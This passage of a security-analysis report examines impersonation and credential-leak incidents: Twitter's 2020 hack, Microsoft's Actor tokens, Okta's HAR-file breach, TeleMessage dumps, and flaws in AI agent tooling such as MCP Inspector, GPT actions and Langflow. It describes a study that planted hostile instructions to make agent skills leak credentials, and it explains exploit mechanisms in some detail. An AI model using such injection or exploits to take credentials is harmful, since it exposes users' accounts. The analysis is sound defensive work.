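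Neither explanation covers the whole attack. Once an attacker had logged in with Tom's token, the server was no longer applying the wrong user's authority. The theft could spread so far because the stolen token had enough permissions to open View As again from Tom's account. A token that allowed only video uploads would probably have stopped the chain at the first friend.

View As also had less need for Tom's authority than the administrative features in Canvas have for a student's. An administrator acting as a student may have to submit an assignment or open a page that only the student can reach, but Nadia only wanted to know which parts of her profile Tom could see. In principle, Facebook could work that out from her privacy settings and her connection to Tom, without a token that let anyone act for him.

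## Support consoles and impersonation tokens, 2020 to 2025

Any Facebook user could open View As, but online services also give their own staff and software the power to act on customers' accounts. Customers usually cannot see or limit its use. In July 2020, attackers gained this kind of power at Twitter by deceiving employees. In 2025, a researcher found that outsiders could have used a token designed for Microsoft's own services to act as almost any user of Entra ID, Microsoft's login system.

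### The Twitter takeover

On 15 July 2020, attackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk, Apple and others, and posted messages promising to double any bitcoin people sent them. New York's Department of Financial Services investigated as a regulator of cryptocurrency companies, several of which had also lost control of their accounts. It published its report that October. Cooley (2020) summarized the findings in *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial* and put the theft at over $118,000.

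The attackers began by phoning employees, posing as Twitter's IT department and offering help with the VPN, the connection employees used to reach Twitter's network from home. The offer was plausible because the VPN had often failed since the company moved to remote work in March. The attackers then sent the employees to a copy of the VPN login page. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Cybersecurity Lessons from the Twitter Hack as New York's Chief Financial Services*, a law firm's summary of the report, the attackers entered the passwords on the real page as employees typed them into the copy. This triggered the second login step, a confirmation request sent to the employees' phones, and some employees approved it.

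The regulator found that the attackers used four employees' logins. Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) adds that some of the employees the attackers first deceived could not use the account tools. The attackers used these employees' logins to learn how Twitter's support teams worked, then targeted employees who did have access.

The attackers used the tools to target 130 accounts. They reset the passwords of 45 and posted from them, opened the private message inboxes of 36, and downloaded the account data of seven. They also sold access to some accounts. Joseph O'Connor, a British man who agreed to pay $10,000 for one, received a five-year prison sentence in June 2023 for this and several other crimes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses*.

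The cryptocurrency companies Coinbase, Square and Gemini prevented much larger losses by blocking the attackers' bitcoin addresses within 40 minutes of losing control of their own Twitter accounts. Coinbase alone stopped about 5,670 transfers worth about $1.3 million, roughly eleven times what the attackers stole. These figures come from the regulator, as reported in Duo's *New York Wants Social Media Companies to be Regulated*.

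### Who could use Twitter's tools

The regulator found that more than 1,000 Twitter employees could use the internal tools, although their jobs were limited to maintaining accounts, reviewing content and handling reports of rule-breaking. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) reports a similar figure from two former employees, who also counted contractors. A Twitter spokeswoman confirmed a larger number, 1,500 employees and contractors, in a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral. That number seems to cover everyone who handled accounts or reviewed content, so it may include people without the most powerful tools.

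Twitter maintained that it strictly limited access to the tools and granted it only for valid business reasons. This could be true even if a thousand people had access, because each may have had a valid reason. But the attackers could then try any of them, and needed only a few to make a mistake.

The regulator thought a login was not enough protection for tools this powerful and suggested requiring a second employee's approval. This would have made the attack harder, though perhaps not impossible, because the attackers had four employees' logins. If two of those employees could approve each other's requests, the attackers could have approved their own.

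The regulator also criticized Twitter for having had no chief information security officer since December 2019. That vacancy is harder to connect to the attack, and the regulator was using the case to argue for a new body to oversee large social media companies. Its criticism of the internal tools is better supported, because Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, told investors that the company "fell behind" both in protecting employees from this kind of deception and in restricting those tools.

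Two former Twitter employees told Bloomberg that contractors had misused the tools in 2017 and 2018, creating bogus help-desk requests to look at celebrities' accounts, including Beyoncé's. Twitter's spokeswoman disputed the former employees' description of the company's oversight. If they were right, requiring a reason for each access gives little protection when the person seeking access can also write the reason.

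After the attack, Twitter temporarily restricted the tools, which slowed its responses to support requests and reported posts. In September 2020, Twitter announced longer-term changes. Staff would need a specific justification to access customer data, and the company would monitor more closely for suspicious logins. It was also giving employees security keys, which confirm a login only on the genuine site.

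The keys address the trick that the attackers used. They do less to stop a dishonest employee, and they don't protect credentials already stored in a support system, like those attackers took from Okta in 2023.

### How Microsoft's Actor tokens worked

Organizations use Entra ID to manage logins to Microsoft's products and many others. Each organization has its own area of the service, called a tenant, and an administrator in one tenant should have no power in another.

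Microsoft's products sometimes need to do something for a user in another product. For example, when someone creates certain kinds of group through Exchange, Microsoft's email system, Exchange creates the group in Entra ID on that person's behalf. Exchange did this with an Actor token, which Microsoft had not documented publicly. Mollema (2025), in *One Token to rule them all*, explained how the tokens worked:

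1. Exchange obtained an Actor token from Microsoft. The token identified Exchange and carried a digital signature, which proved that it was genuine.
2. Exchange wrote a second token that named the user it was acting for, and put the Actor token inside it. The second token had no signature.
3. The receiving service checked the Actor token and then treated the request as coming from the named user.

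The receiving service could therefore verify that Exchange was making the request, but it had no proof that the user had asked for anything. A single Actor token let Exchange act as anyone in the organization with that service for 24 hours.

Dirk-jan Mollema, a Dutch security researcher, listed the protections that the tokens lacked:

- Microsoft kept no log of issuing an Actor token. Exchange could write the second token without contacting Entra ID, so that left no log there either.
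- Nobody could revoke an Actor token during its 24 hours.
- The tokens bypassed Conditional Access, the rules an organization sets for logins, such as requiring a second login step.

### The check that Azure AD Graph missed

An outsider could get an Actor token for their own organization. Some companies ran their own Exchange servers alongside Microsoft's, and Microsoft let them hold a credential that those servers could use to log in as Exchange. An Actor token obtained with this credential should have worked only for users in the same organization, but Azure AD Graph, an old interface for managing Entra ID, did not check that the token and the named user belonged to the same organization.

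Mollema found the flaw while preparing two conference talks. In one test, he sent a request naming a different organization from the one that had obtained the token, and expected it to be rejected. The interface returned a message that the user could not be found, which suggested that it had accepted the token. He then confirmed, using test organizations, that he could act as a Global Administrator, who controls an organization's accounts and settings. An attacker with that access could have reached the organization's email, files and cloud servers. Mollema thought the separate clouds Microsoft runs for some countries were probably safe from an attack that started outside them, but he could not test this.

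An attacker also needed an internal identifier for someone in the target organization. Mollema estimated that finding one by trial and error would take minutes to hours. Guest accounts would have made it faster, because a guest's record in one organization contained the identifier for that person's account in their home organization. An attacker could therefore have moved from one organization to the next, much as the View As attackers moved from friend to friend. Mollema believed that someone could, within minutes, have gathered enough information to enter most organizations. He was projecting from tests of the individual steps, which he ran only in his own test organizations.

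Azure AD Graph did not log when someone read data, so an attacker could have copied user details, security policies and the recovery keys for encrypted disks without leaving a trace. Changes usually left a record, which showed the impersonated administrator's account name beside Exchange's display name. An investigator who didn't know about Actor tokens would probably have blamed the administrator. Mollema and two other researchers used this mismatch to write a search that organizations could run on their own logs.

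### The fix, the score and the question of abuse

Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, the day he found it. Microsoft asked him the next day to stop testing, released a fix worldwide on 17 July, and confirmed on 23 July that it had resolved the problem. On 6 August, it also stopped customers from using Exchange's credential to get Actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2025-55241 on 4 September, and Mollema published his account on 17 September.

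The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Some coverage gives lower scores. Practical 365's *Death by Token* (2025) reports that the score rose from 9.0 to 10, and that Microsoft later argued for a score between 8.7 and 9.0 because finding a user's identifier took "measurable effort". The 8.7 may also come from a standard adjustment for flaws that have a fix and no proven exploit code, which lowers a score of 10 to exactly 8.7.

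Tom Gallagher, a vice president at Microsoft's Security Response Center, told The Stack (2025) that the company had found no evidence of abuse. SecurityWeek's *All Microsoft Entra Tenants Were Exposed to Silent Compromise via Invisible Actor* (2025) reported that Microsoft's advisory said customers did not need to do anything. But Practical 365 advised administrators to search their logs, and asked how Microsoft could know that nobody had used the flaw when the tokens left no record.

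Microsoft may have had records that its customers lacked, since Mollema wrote that the company had checked its internal telemetry. But Microsoft did not explain what those records covered, so outsiders cannot tell how much its statement rules out. Twitter, by contrast, could count the accounts that attackers had posted from and the inboxes they had opened.

### Mollema's case against the design

Mollema called the missing check "a bad oversight" but mostly criticized the tokens themselves, saying that their design "never should have existed". He thought the flaw could have such a large impact and leave so little evidence only because the tokens lacked almost every normal protection.

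One could argue that the validation check mattered more than the design of Actor tokens. Microsoft closed the route between organizations in three days by correcting how Azure AD Graph validated the tokens, without having to replace them. After the fix, an Actor token stolen from one organization would no longer have endangered the others.

Mollema's earlier research shows why this reply is incomplete. The first attack in *Hacking Every Entra ID Tenant With Actor Tokens* would succeed even if every check between organizations worked correctly. An attacker who broke into a company's own Exchange server could take the credential stored there, log in as Exchange, and act as any of the company's users in Microsoft's email and file services. The design already exposed every user in that organization, and the missing check extended the problem to nearly all organizations.

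### Microsoft's plan to retire this kind of access

Microsoft had criticized the same kind of access six days before Mollema's report. In *Enhancing Microsoft 365 security by eliminating high-privilege access* (2025), Naresh Kannan, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, described services that could "impersonate other users without providing any proof of user context". Kannan warned that such access made a leaked token or a compromised service much more dangerous.

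More than 200 engineers had worked on removing it and had dealt with over 1,000 cases. They retired old login protocols and narrowed what services could reach. For example, a service that needed to read certain SharePoint sites would get permission for only those sites. In many cases, the engineers also had to redesign the underlying system, which helps explain why the work was unfinished.

Microsoft had also been trying to retire Azure AD Graph for years. In June, a Microsoft employee posting as krbash (2025) told customers in *Important Update* that the remaining applications would lose access to it in early September. Mollema found the flaw less than two months before that planned cutoff.

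After Mollema's report, Gallagher said that Microsoft had accelerated its work to retire the old protocol. Mollema objected that the company had not disclosed how many services still used the tokens. In later slides, he reported that Microsoft's hosted Exchange and SharePoint services no longer accepted the tokens. He also wrote that use between Microsoft's internal systems "seems to be further reduced", which suggests that some use remained.

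Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026), a summary of progress in the wider security programme, describes an AI system that examines a service's code, identity settings and network together to find weaknesses that a review of one layer would miss. Microsoft's engineers confirmed over 90% of the system's findings. The summary does not mention Actor tokens, but the Entra flaw would be a good test for such a system because it arose from the combination of the tokens and the missing check.

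### Hardy's three questions applied to both cases

| | Twitter, 2020 | Entra ID, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the action? | An attacker logged in as an employee | Anyone with an Actor token from their own organization |
| Whose authority did the system use? | The employee's, which covered any customer's account | That of the user named in the unsigned token |
| Which check should have compared the two? | Confirmation by a second employee or the account's owner | A comparison of the token's organization with the user's |

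Twitter's failure was mainly one of authentication, and the employees' broad authority made it much worse. The attackers deceived employees into giving away their logins, then used those logins to change customers' accounts. The support tool was not a confused deputy in the usual sense, because it did only what the employee whose login it received had permission to do.

Azure AD Graph fits Gallo's definition better. It could open every organization's data, while the attacker could open only their own organization's data and chose the target by naming a user. But unlike Tymshare's operating system, which applied its permissions correctly, Azure AD Graph accepted an identity claim it should have rejected. Microsoft's catalogue entry accordingly classifies the flaw as improper authentication. ServiceNow's software for AI agents later had a flaw in how it identified users.

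The design of the Actor tokens resembles Hardy's compiler more than the flaw does. The compiler's license covered any file in its directory that a customer named, and an Actor token covered any user Exchange named in the organization. Neither system required evidence that the person affected had agreed.

Asking for that evidence would have helped in both cases, but providers cannot always get it. Twitter's support staff need to help people who have lost access to their accounts and may have no reliable way to prove who they are. Some of Microsoft's services run when no user is present to authorize them. In such cases, the provider has to limit what the employee or service can do and log their actions. Microsoft did neither well with its Actor tokens.

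## Credentials left in troubleshooting files, 2023 to 2025

Support staff can sometimes investigate a problem without logging in as the customer, by asking the customer to record what went wrong and send them the file. The file may contain credentials that the customer's browser or server was using at the time, and anyone who reads it may be able to use them. This risk can be overlooked because a file cannot change anyone's settings, so sharing one seems safer than impersonation.

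### Why a good record of a fault contains secrets

Okta, a company that manages logins for other organizations, uses HAR files to reproduce what a customer's browser did. A HAR file records what the browser sent and received, including the session token it sends with every request. In *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System*, Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, warned that attackers can use these tokens to impersonate the customer.

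Amira could delete the token before sending the trace. But if the fault concerns her login, the engineers may need to see how the site handled the token.

Memory dumps cause a similar problem on servers. A server may encrypt the messages and passwords it stores, but it usually has to decrypt a message to process it, and a dump made at that moment includes the readable copy. Any passwords and keys in the dump can remain valid for much longer than a session token.

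### How an attacker used Okta's support files

From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an attacker had access to files that 134 Okta customers had sent to the company's support system. Some were HAR files containing session tokens, which the attacker used to take over sessions at five customers. According to *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023), the attacker probably got in through a service account (an account for software rather than a person) that could view and update support cases. An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop, and that Google account held the service account's username and password. Okta thought the attacker had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or personal device.

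Service accounts generally cannot use a second login step, because no person is present to complete it. KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted journalist Dan Goodin, who argued that Okta should have protected its service account in other ways, such as limiting which IP addresses could connect to it.

Customers noticed the attack before Okta did. On 29 September, an IT worker at the password manager company 1Password received an email about a report listing the company's Okta administrators. The worker had not requested the report, according to TechTarget (2023). Help Net Security's *1Password also affected by Okta Support System breach* reports that the attacker used the same session in which a 1Password employee had created a HAR file for Okta. Pedro Canahuati, who had earlier explained the View As bugs for Facebook and was now 1Password's chief technology officer, wrote in *Okta Support System incident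 and 1Password* (2023) that the attacker had not accessed any user data.

On 2 October, an administrator at the security company BeyondTrust uploaded a HAR file that Okta's support staff had requested. Within 30 minutes, the attacker was using the session token in the file (BeyondTrust, 2023). The administrator's account had strong login protection, but the token came from a session that was already logged in.

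BeyondTrust had added a rule that only devices it managed could open Okta's administration console, which blocked the attacker. Okta's main dashboard also required another login step. These restrictions did not cover Okta's API, which the attacker used to create an account named like BeyondTrust's existing service accounts, but BeyondTrust disabled the account before the attacker could use it.

### Why Okta took more than two weeks to find the attacker

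By 3 October, BeyondTrust had concluded that the breach was probably in Okta's support system, while Okta was still considering other explanations. Bradbury told The Record (*Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*) that Okta had first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, because attackers usually stole session tokens in those ways. That was reasonable, but it became less plausible once a second customer reported an attack that also followed a HAR upload.

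Okta was also searching for the wrong log entries. The system recorded one kind of event when someone opened a file from a support case and another when they opened it from a separate list of files, as the attacker did. Okta did not identify the suspicious downloads for 14 days. On 13 October, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the attacker had used, and three days later Okta used it to trace the activity to the service account.

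Okta disabled the account on 17 October and revoked the tokens in the files it knew the attacker had opened. The next day, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, discovered an attacker in its Okta system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues reported in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (2023) that the attacker had taken a token from a Cloudflare support ticket and compromised two employees' accounts. Cloudflare contained the attack before the attacker reached any customer data, and contacted Okta before Okta notified it.

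A gap in Okta's logs most likely explains the timing. The logs omitted the attacker's last hours in the support system, so Okta did not find and revoke some of the stolen tokens until 19 October. Cloudflare's token was probably among them, though neither company says so.

### The wider exposure and the remedies

In late November, Okta announced that the attacker had also downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of all users of the affected support system. Okta had missed this because it recreated the report with filters that the attacker had not used, according to The Record's *Okta security breach affected all customer support system users* (2023). When its investigators removed the filters, the file was much larger. Some US government customers used a separate system and were unaffected.

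The report contained no other contact information for most users (99.6% according to The Record, nearly 97% according to KrebsOnSecurity). A list of names is less dangerous than a session token, but many of the users were Okta administrators, and Okta warned that attackers might use the list to deceive them. About 6% of Okta's customers did not require administrators to use a second login step.

The table below sets out Okta's first four remedies and the part of the attack that each addressed.

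| Remedy | What it addressed |
|---|---|
| Disabling the service account | The attacker's access to support files |
| Blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on work laptops | The likely route by which the password leaked |
| Adding monitoring to the support system | The delay in finding the downloads |
| Requiring administrators to log in again if their network changes | The use of stolen tokens from elsewhere |

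Only the fourth remedy makes a stolen token less useful. At first, customers had to turn it on themselves. Okta later let customers apply a similar restriction to more of its products and grant administrator powers only for as long as they were needed. It also hired the forensics firm Stroz Friedberg, which found no evidence of further malicious activity.

Okta also changed how long the support system keeps data. Deleting files sooner could reduce the number of customers whose files an attacker can read, but it would not have protected BeyondTrust, whose token the attacker used within half an hour. Removing the token from the file before uploading it would have protected the company. Okta recommended this to customers after the attack, in its first public notice.

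### TeleMessage's memory dumps

At Okta, the files came from customers, and the attacker needed a stolen login to reach them. In May 2025, a hacker obtained memory dumps from the messaging company TeleMessage without logging in.

TeleMessage, an Israeli company, sold modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps that archived users' messages. Governments and financial firms bought them because they have to keep records. The company became widely known after a Reuters photograph showed Mike Waltz, then the US national security adviser, using its version of Signal at a cabinet meeting. *The Signal Clone the Trump Admin Uses Was Hacked* (Lee and Cox, 2025) reports that a hacker broke into TeleMessage a few days later and said it had taken 15 to 20 minutes.

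TeleMessage's server ran a monitoring tool, and anyone on the internet could download a copy of the server's memory by opening one of the tool's pages, as Lee (2025) explained in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server*. The page should have required a login or been unreachable from outside. NIST's *CVE-2025-48927 Detail* (2025) lists the flaw as an insecure default setting.

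The dumps contained parts of messages, officials' contact details, and usernames and passwords for TeleMessage's internal control panel. The hacker used them to log in to the panel, where one screen seemed to list 747 people at US Customs and Border Protection. NIST's *CVE-2025-48928 Detail* (2025), a separate entry on the passwords, notes that a password previously sent to the server would be in the dump.

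Signal normally encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. TeleMessage claimed that its version preserved this protection, but Lee and Cox reported that the dumps contained unencrypted messages being sent to the archive.

Lee belongs to Distributed Denial of Secrets, a collective that publishes leaked data. The collective later gave journalists and researchers 410 gigabytes of these dumps. Reuters found more than 60 government users in the data, including diplomatic staff, members of the Secret Service and at least one White House employee. The messages covered about one day, and many were incomplete. Reuters said it found nothing clearly sensitive in its limited review, and no chats by Waltz or other cabinet officials. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency specialist, told Reuters that a record of who talked to whom, and when, would still be valuable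 to a foreign intelligence service.

US authorities responded in several ways:

- Customs and Border Protection disabled the app immediately, as Nextgov's *Signal clone used by Waltz to archive messages suspends services* (2025) reported. TeleMessage's owner, Smarsh, suspended the service on 5 May.
- Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department to investigate whether TeleMessage had broken the law by selling insecure products to the government. The Senate Finance Committee (2025) published his letter, which also mentions a second hacker.
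- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised users to stop using the product unless Smarsh told them how to use it safely. In mid-May, it added a related encryption flaw to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited, according to SecurityWeek.
- On 1 July, CISA added the two memory-dump flaws to the list and gave federal agencies until 22 July to fix them or stop using the product.

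### The Microsoft crash dump that nobody found

A crash dump can also seem to explain a theft when there is no evidence that it was involved. In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and investigators linked to China read email at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft used to mark access tokens as genuine. With the key, the attackers could make their own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but another flaw let the attackers use it to open organizations' email too.

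In September 2023, Microsoft explained how hackers had stolen one of its signing keys. According to TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, the company wrote that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and that a timing error had left the key in the crash dump. The dump was then moved to a debugging environment, which the attackers could reach after compromising an engineer's account. Microsoft said it had corrected the timing error and the failure to detect the key.

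But Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November 2023 that it had realized its post was inaccurate soon after publishing it, but it did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider and a quantum computer that could break the encryption. When the Board finished its review, the company still did not know how the attackers had obtained the key.

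Lawfare judged that the crash-dump explanation had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible", so the case should not count as an example of a diagnostic leak. Microsoft's corrections may have made its crash dumps safer, but they are not evidence that the key escaped through one. The case shows that Microsoft considered such a leak technically feasible, even in a system that was supposed to remove secrets from its dumps.

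### How copied authority differs from a confused deputy

At Okta, the attacker copied BeyondTrust's token from a file and used it directly, and Okta's service accepted it because it was valid. This differs from a confused deputy attack, in which the attacker tricks a program into using its own privileges on the attacker's behalf.

Hardy's three questions are useful here too. The attacker requested the actions, and Okta's service performed them with the BeyondTrust administrator's authority. The useful check would have compared the device or network presenting the token with the one used to log in. BeyondTrust's own rule made a similar comparison for the administration console and stopped the attacker there.

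The TeleMessage case is less clear-cut. The monitoring page could read the server's memory, and it returned a copy on request to an outsider who had no such access. That meets Gallo's conditions for a confused deputy, although "a page with no login" is a simpler description. However, the hacker no longer needed the page after obtaining the passwords.

Fixing a confused deputy stops the attacker from using its authority, but after a credential leak the company must also revoke every credential the attacker took, which requires knowing which ones were taken. Okta closed the attacker's access to its support system on 17 October, but Cloudflare still had to deal with a stolen token the next day. Hardy's capabilities would not solve this problem if programs stored them as text in a trace, because anyone who copied the text would also gain the authority.

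### Secrets in the output of AI agents

Programmers often print a value to the screen to check that their code works. When an AI agent runs the code, the model receives the printed text along with the result, so a printed access token becomes part of the conversation.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often this happens in agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an agent new abilities. They took a random sample of 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP, and examined them in stages:

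1. They searched the instructions and code for signs that a skill handled credentials unsafely, which left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these in a sandbox with fake credentials. They tested it three times on ordinary tasks and three times with hostile instructions planted in material it read. This left 1,427 skills with suspicious behaviour.
3. Three researchers compared what each skill did with what it was supposed to do.

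Confirmed credential leaks occurred in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 leaked credentials through carelessness. The careless skills had 1,371 separate problems, and 1,007 of those (73.5%) exposed information through logs, debugging output or replies from other services. These 1,007 problems occurred in 352 skills, about 2% of the sample. One skill for Google's office software printed both an access token and a refresh token, which a program can use to obtain new access tokens.

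When people run a skill on their own computer with their own credentials, they may be the only ones who can see a token that appears in the conversation. The danger increases if they share the conversation, or if a prompt injection gets the agent to reveal the token. Sending such a conversation to a support team would be much like what Okta customers did when they uploaded HAR files.

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked credentials during normal execution. However, 237 of the 520 did not leak consistently until the researchers planted hostile instructions. Those 237 skills are still unsafe, but the risk depends on someone attacking them.

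The skills also had ambient authority, because many agent systems run them directly on the user's computer. A weather skill may therefore be able to read the user's cloud passwords, and one malicious one in the sample secretly sent the user's credential file to an attacker.

Chen and colleagues also found 107 skills with credentials written directly into the code or accompanying files. After they reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of these cases, but some of the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. Deleting a credential from the original does not stop it working in the copies, so the developer also has to cancel it with the service that issued it.

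## Test buttons, inspectors and sandboxes for AI agents, 2025 to 2026

The carelessly written agent skills in Chen and colleagues' sample leaked credentials by printing them. Tools for building and testing agents can expose more than credentials, because a test usually takes a real action, such as starting a program, sending a request from a company's server, or running code. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found flaws in three such tools that let outsiders trigger these actions with someone else's authority. Attackers later exploited one of the tools, Langflow.

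### MCP Inspector

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol. Its developer usually wants to try the tools by hand before connecting them to a model. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, provides an official debugging tool for this called MCP Inspector. Lumelsky (2025) explained in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* that it has two parts. One is a web page where the developer tries the tools and sees the replies. The other is a proxy, a small server on the developer's computer that passes messages between the page and the MCP server.

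The proxy can also start the MCP server by running a program with the developer's permissions, but it did not check that requests came from the Inspector's page. Anyone who could get a message to the proxy could make it run a program of their choice, then read the developer's files, take stored credentials, or try to reach other computers on the network. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function and lists GitHub's severity score of 9.4 out of 10.

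Avi Lumelsky, a researcher at the security company Oligo, showed that outsiders could reach the Inspector's proxy even when it accepted messages only from the developer's own computer. The developer's web browser runs on that computer, so a malicious page could send requests to the proxy through an old weakness in major browsers. The developer only had to open the page while the Inspector was running. Oligo also found copies of the Inspector that accepted messages directly from the internet.

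According to heise's *AI developer tool MCP Inspector*, the documentation included an instruction to run the proxy only on trusted networks. Following it did not protect against an attack through the browser, because a developer on a trusted network could still open an untrustworthy web page.

This was a case of cross-site request forgery, the attack Tyler Close used as an example in arguing against access lists. Unlike in Close's example, the browser had no login to attach, because the proxy applied the developer's authority to every request it received, an extreme form of ambient authority. The proxy was also a confused deputy by Gallo's definition, because it ran programs on the computer at the request of a website that had no right to run them.

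Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.14.1. The proxy now requires a session token, which an outside web page does not have, and checks which website a request comes from. Lumelsky compared the token to the one that Jupyter, a tool for running code in a browser, uses by default.

Another researcher reported the problem to Anthropic on 26 March 2025, about three weeks before Oligo did. The database published its entry on 13 June. OpenCVE's *MCP Inspector proxy server lacks authentication between the Inspector client and proxy* (2025) lists exploitation as "none", but that assessment dates from mid-2025, and an attack on one developer's laptop might never have become public.

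Version 0.16.6 later fixed a second flaw. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package*, the Inspector did not properly check a web address it received from a remote MCP server, so a malicious server could use the Inspector to run commands on the developer's computer. The new session token probably didn't prevent this, because the harmful request would have come from the Inspector's own page. Debugging tools are especially exposed to such attacks because developers use them to examine servers they don't yet have reason to trust.

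### The Test button for custom GPTs

An attacker who misused the Inspector gained one developer's authority. When a company hosts the test function on its own servers, the test may have the company's authority.

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up for a particular purpose. The user can give it "actions", which let it call outside services, for example to look up the weather. While setting up an action, the user can press a Test button to check that it works. *ChatGPT Exploited Through SSRF Flaw in Custom GPT Actions* (Underhill, 2025) reported that OpenAI's own servers then send the request. Jacob Krut, a security engineer at Open Security, noticed this while building a custom GPT.

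OpenAI ran these servers on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. A program on an Azure server often needs to prove its identity to other Azure services. Instead of storing a password on the server, it can request an access token from an internal address called the Instance Metadata Service. The request requires no password because only software running on the server should be able to reach that address.

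OpenAI's test function did not properly check the addresses that users entered. Security engineers call this flaw server-side request forgery, because an outsider can choose where a trusted server sends its request. Krut got the function to send a request to the identity service and received a valid token for the interface that manages Azure resources. Azure has a safeguard against such requests, but BeyondMachines reported that the settings for custom GPT actions gave Krut enough control over the request to satisfy the safeguard.

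Hardy's three questions have clear answers here:

- Krut asked for the action when he entered an address and pressed Test.
- The system used the authority of OpenAI's server, which could reach the internal address and had an Azure identity.
- Before sending the request, the test function should have compared the address with what a custom GPT's builder was entitled to reach.

This is the closest match to Hardy's compiler among the cases since 2018. The Tymshare customer named a file to receive debugging output, and Krut named an address to receive a test request. Both features were meant to let users choose the destination, and both programs could reach destinations that the user could not. Krut chose the target and had no right to the result, so the case also passes Gallo's two additional tests.

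The compiler overwrote a file, whereas the Test button showed the developer the reply, as a test is meant to do. The confused deputy therefore caused a credential leak like the one at Okta.

SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reported that OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and patched it quickly. BeyondMachines suggested that the token might have let an attacker list cloud resources and change their settings, but that depends on the permissions OpenAI had given the server. According to Underhill, Krut said the flaw was not the most severe he had found. The reports describe no use of the flaw apart from Krut's research.

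Underhill recommended several protections for similar systems. One is to let the server contact only approved outside services, which is effective but would stop users from connecting whatever service they like, as the feature is meant to allow. Another is to block the identity service's address, but this could leave other internal addresses reachable. In that respect it resembles blocking only the name BILL, an option Hardy rejected.

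Underhill also advised limiting the permissions of the server's cloud identity. If the servers that send test requests had no cloud identity, a misdirected test could not return a token for one. The company would still need to isolate those servers from its internal network. If a platform ran tests with maker credentials (the stored login of the person who built the agent), a similar mistake could expose that person's accounts.

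### Langflow's code check

Langflow is an open-source program for building AI agents by connecting blocks on a screen. One block might send text to a model and another might search a database. Users can also write their own blocks in Python, and Langflow has a function that checks whether this code is valid before it goes into an agent.

Langflow had a function that checked code by running parts of it, and the function did not require a login. Anyone who could reach a Langflow server could therefore run code there with the server's permissions. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3 noticed the function within minutes of opening Langflow's source code. Sunkavally (2025) explained in *Unsafe at Any Speed* that the flaw had been in the program since its earliest versions, about two years before. More than 500 Langflow servers were reachable from the internet when he published his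 account.

Horizon3 reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and tried several routes before getting a response from DataStax, one of the companies behind Langflow. The developers released a fix in version 1.3.0 on 31 March. On 9 April, someone else published exploit code, and Horizon3 released its details of the flaw the same day.

US authorities recorded real attacks on this flaw, CVE-2025-3248. On 5 May 2025, CISA added it to the *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, which also includes the TeleMessage flaws, and gave federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it.

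Langflow 1.3.0 put the function behind a login, but logged-in users could still use it to run code. Sunkavally did not consider this a serious problem, because Langflow lets logged-in users run their own code by design and has no sandbox for it. He also thought several earlier reports of critical vulnerabilities in Langflow looked questionable, because they seemed to describe people doing what the product already allowed, or servers with no login.

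That objection is fair if everyone with an account is trusted to control the server. But the login is then the only barrier between a stranger and the server, so the fix failed wherever the login was missing.

### The second flaw in the same function

On 18 July 2025, researchers at Trend Micro reported that outsiders could still run code through the checking function. Their report went through the company's Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws to software makers and later publishes them. The initiative's *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) shows that it asked for updates in September and for a fix in October, then warned in December that it would publish the flaw without a fix. It published the flaw on 9 January 2026 and advised users to restrict who could interact with Langflow.

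The Zero Day Initiative published two closely related entries about the function that day. Attackers later exploited one of the vulnerabilities, CVE-2026-0770. The initiative stated that this attack required no login, although version 1.3.0 had added a login requirement. This is probably because many servers had the login turned off. Resecurity's *Exploiting Langflow's validate_code() Endpoint for Remote Code Execution* mentions a single-user mode that turns it off.

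The published version ranges conflict. Cal-CSIC's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability Identifed in LangFlow*, an advisory from California's state cybersecurity centre, lists all versions up to 1.7.3 as affected. But one of its references lists only versions before 1.3.0, which would make this almost the same flaw as the one from 2025.

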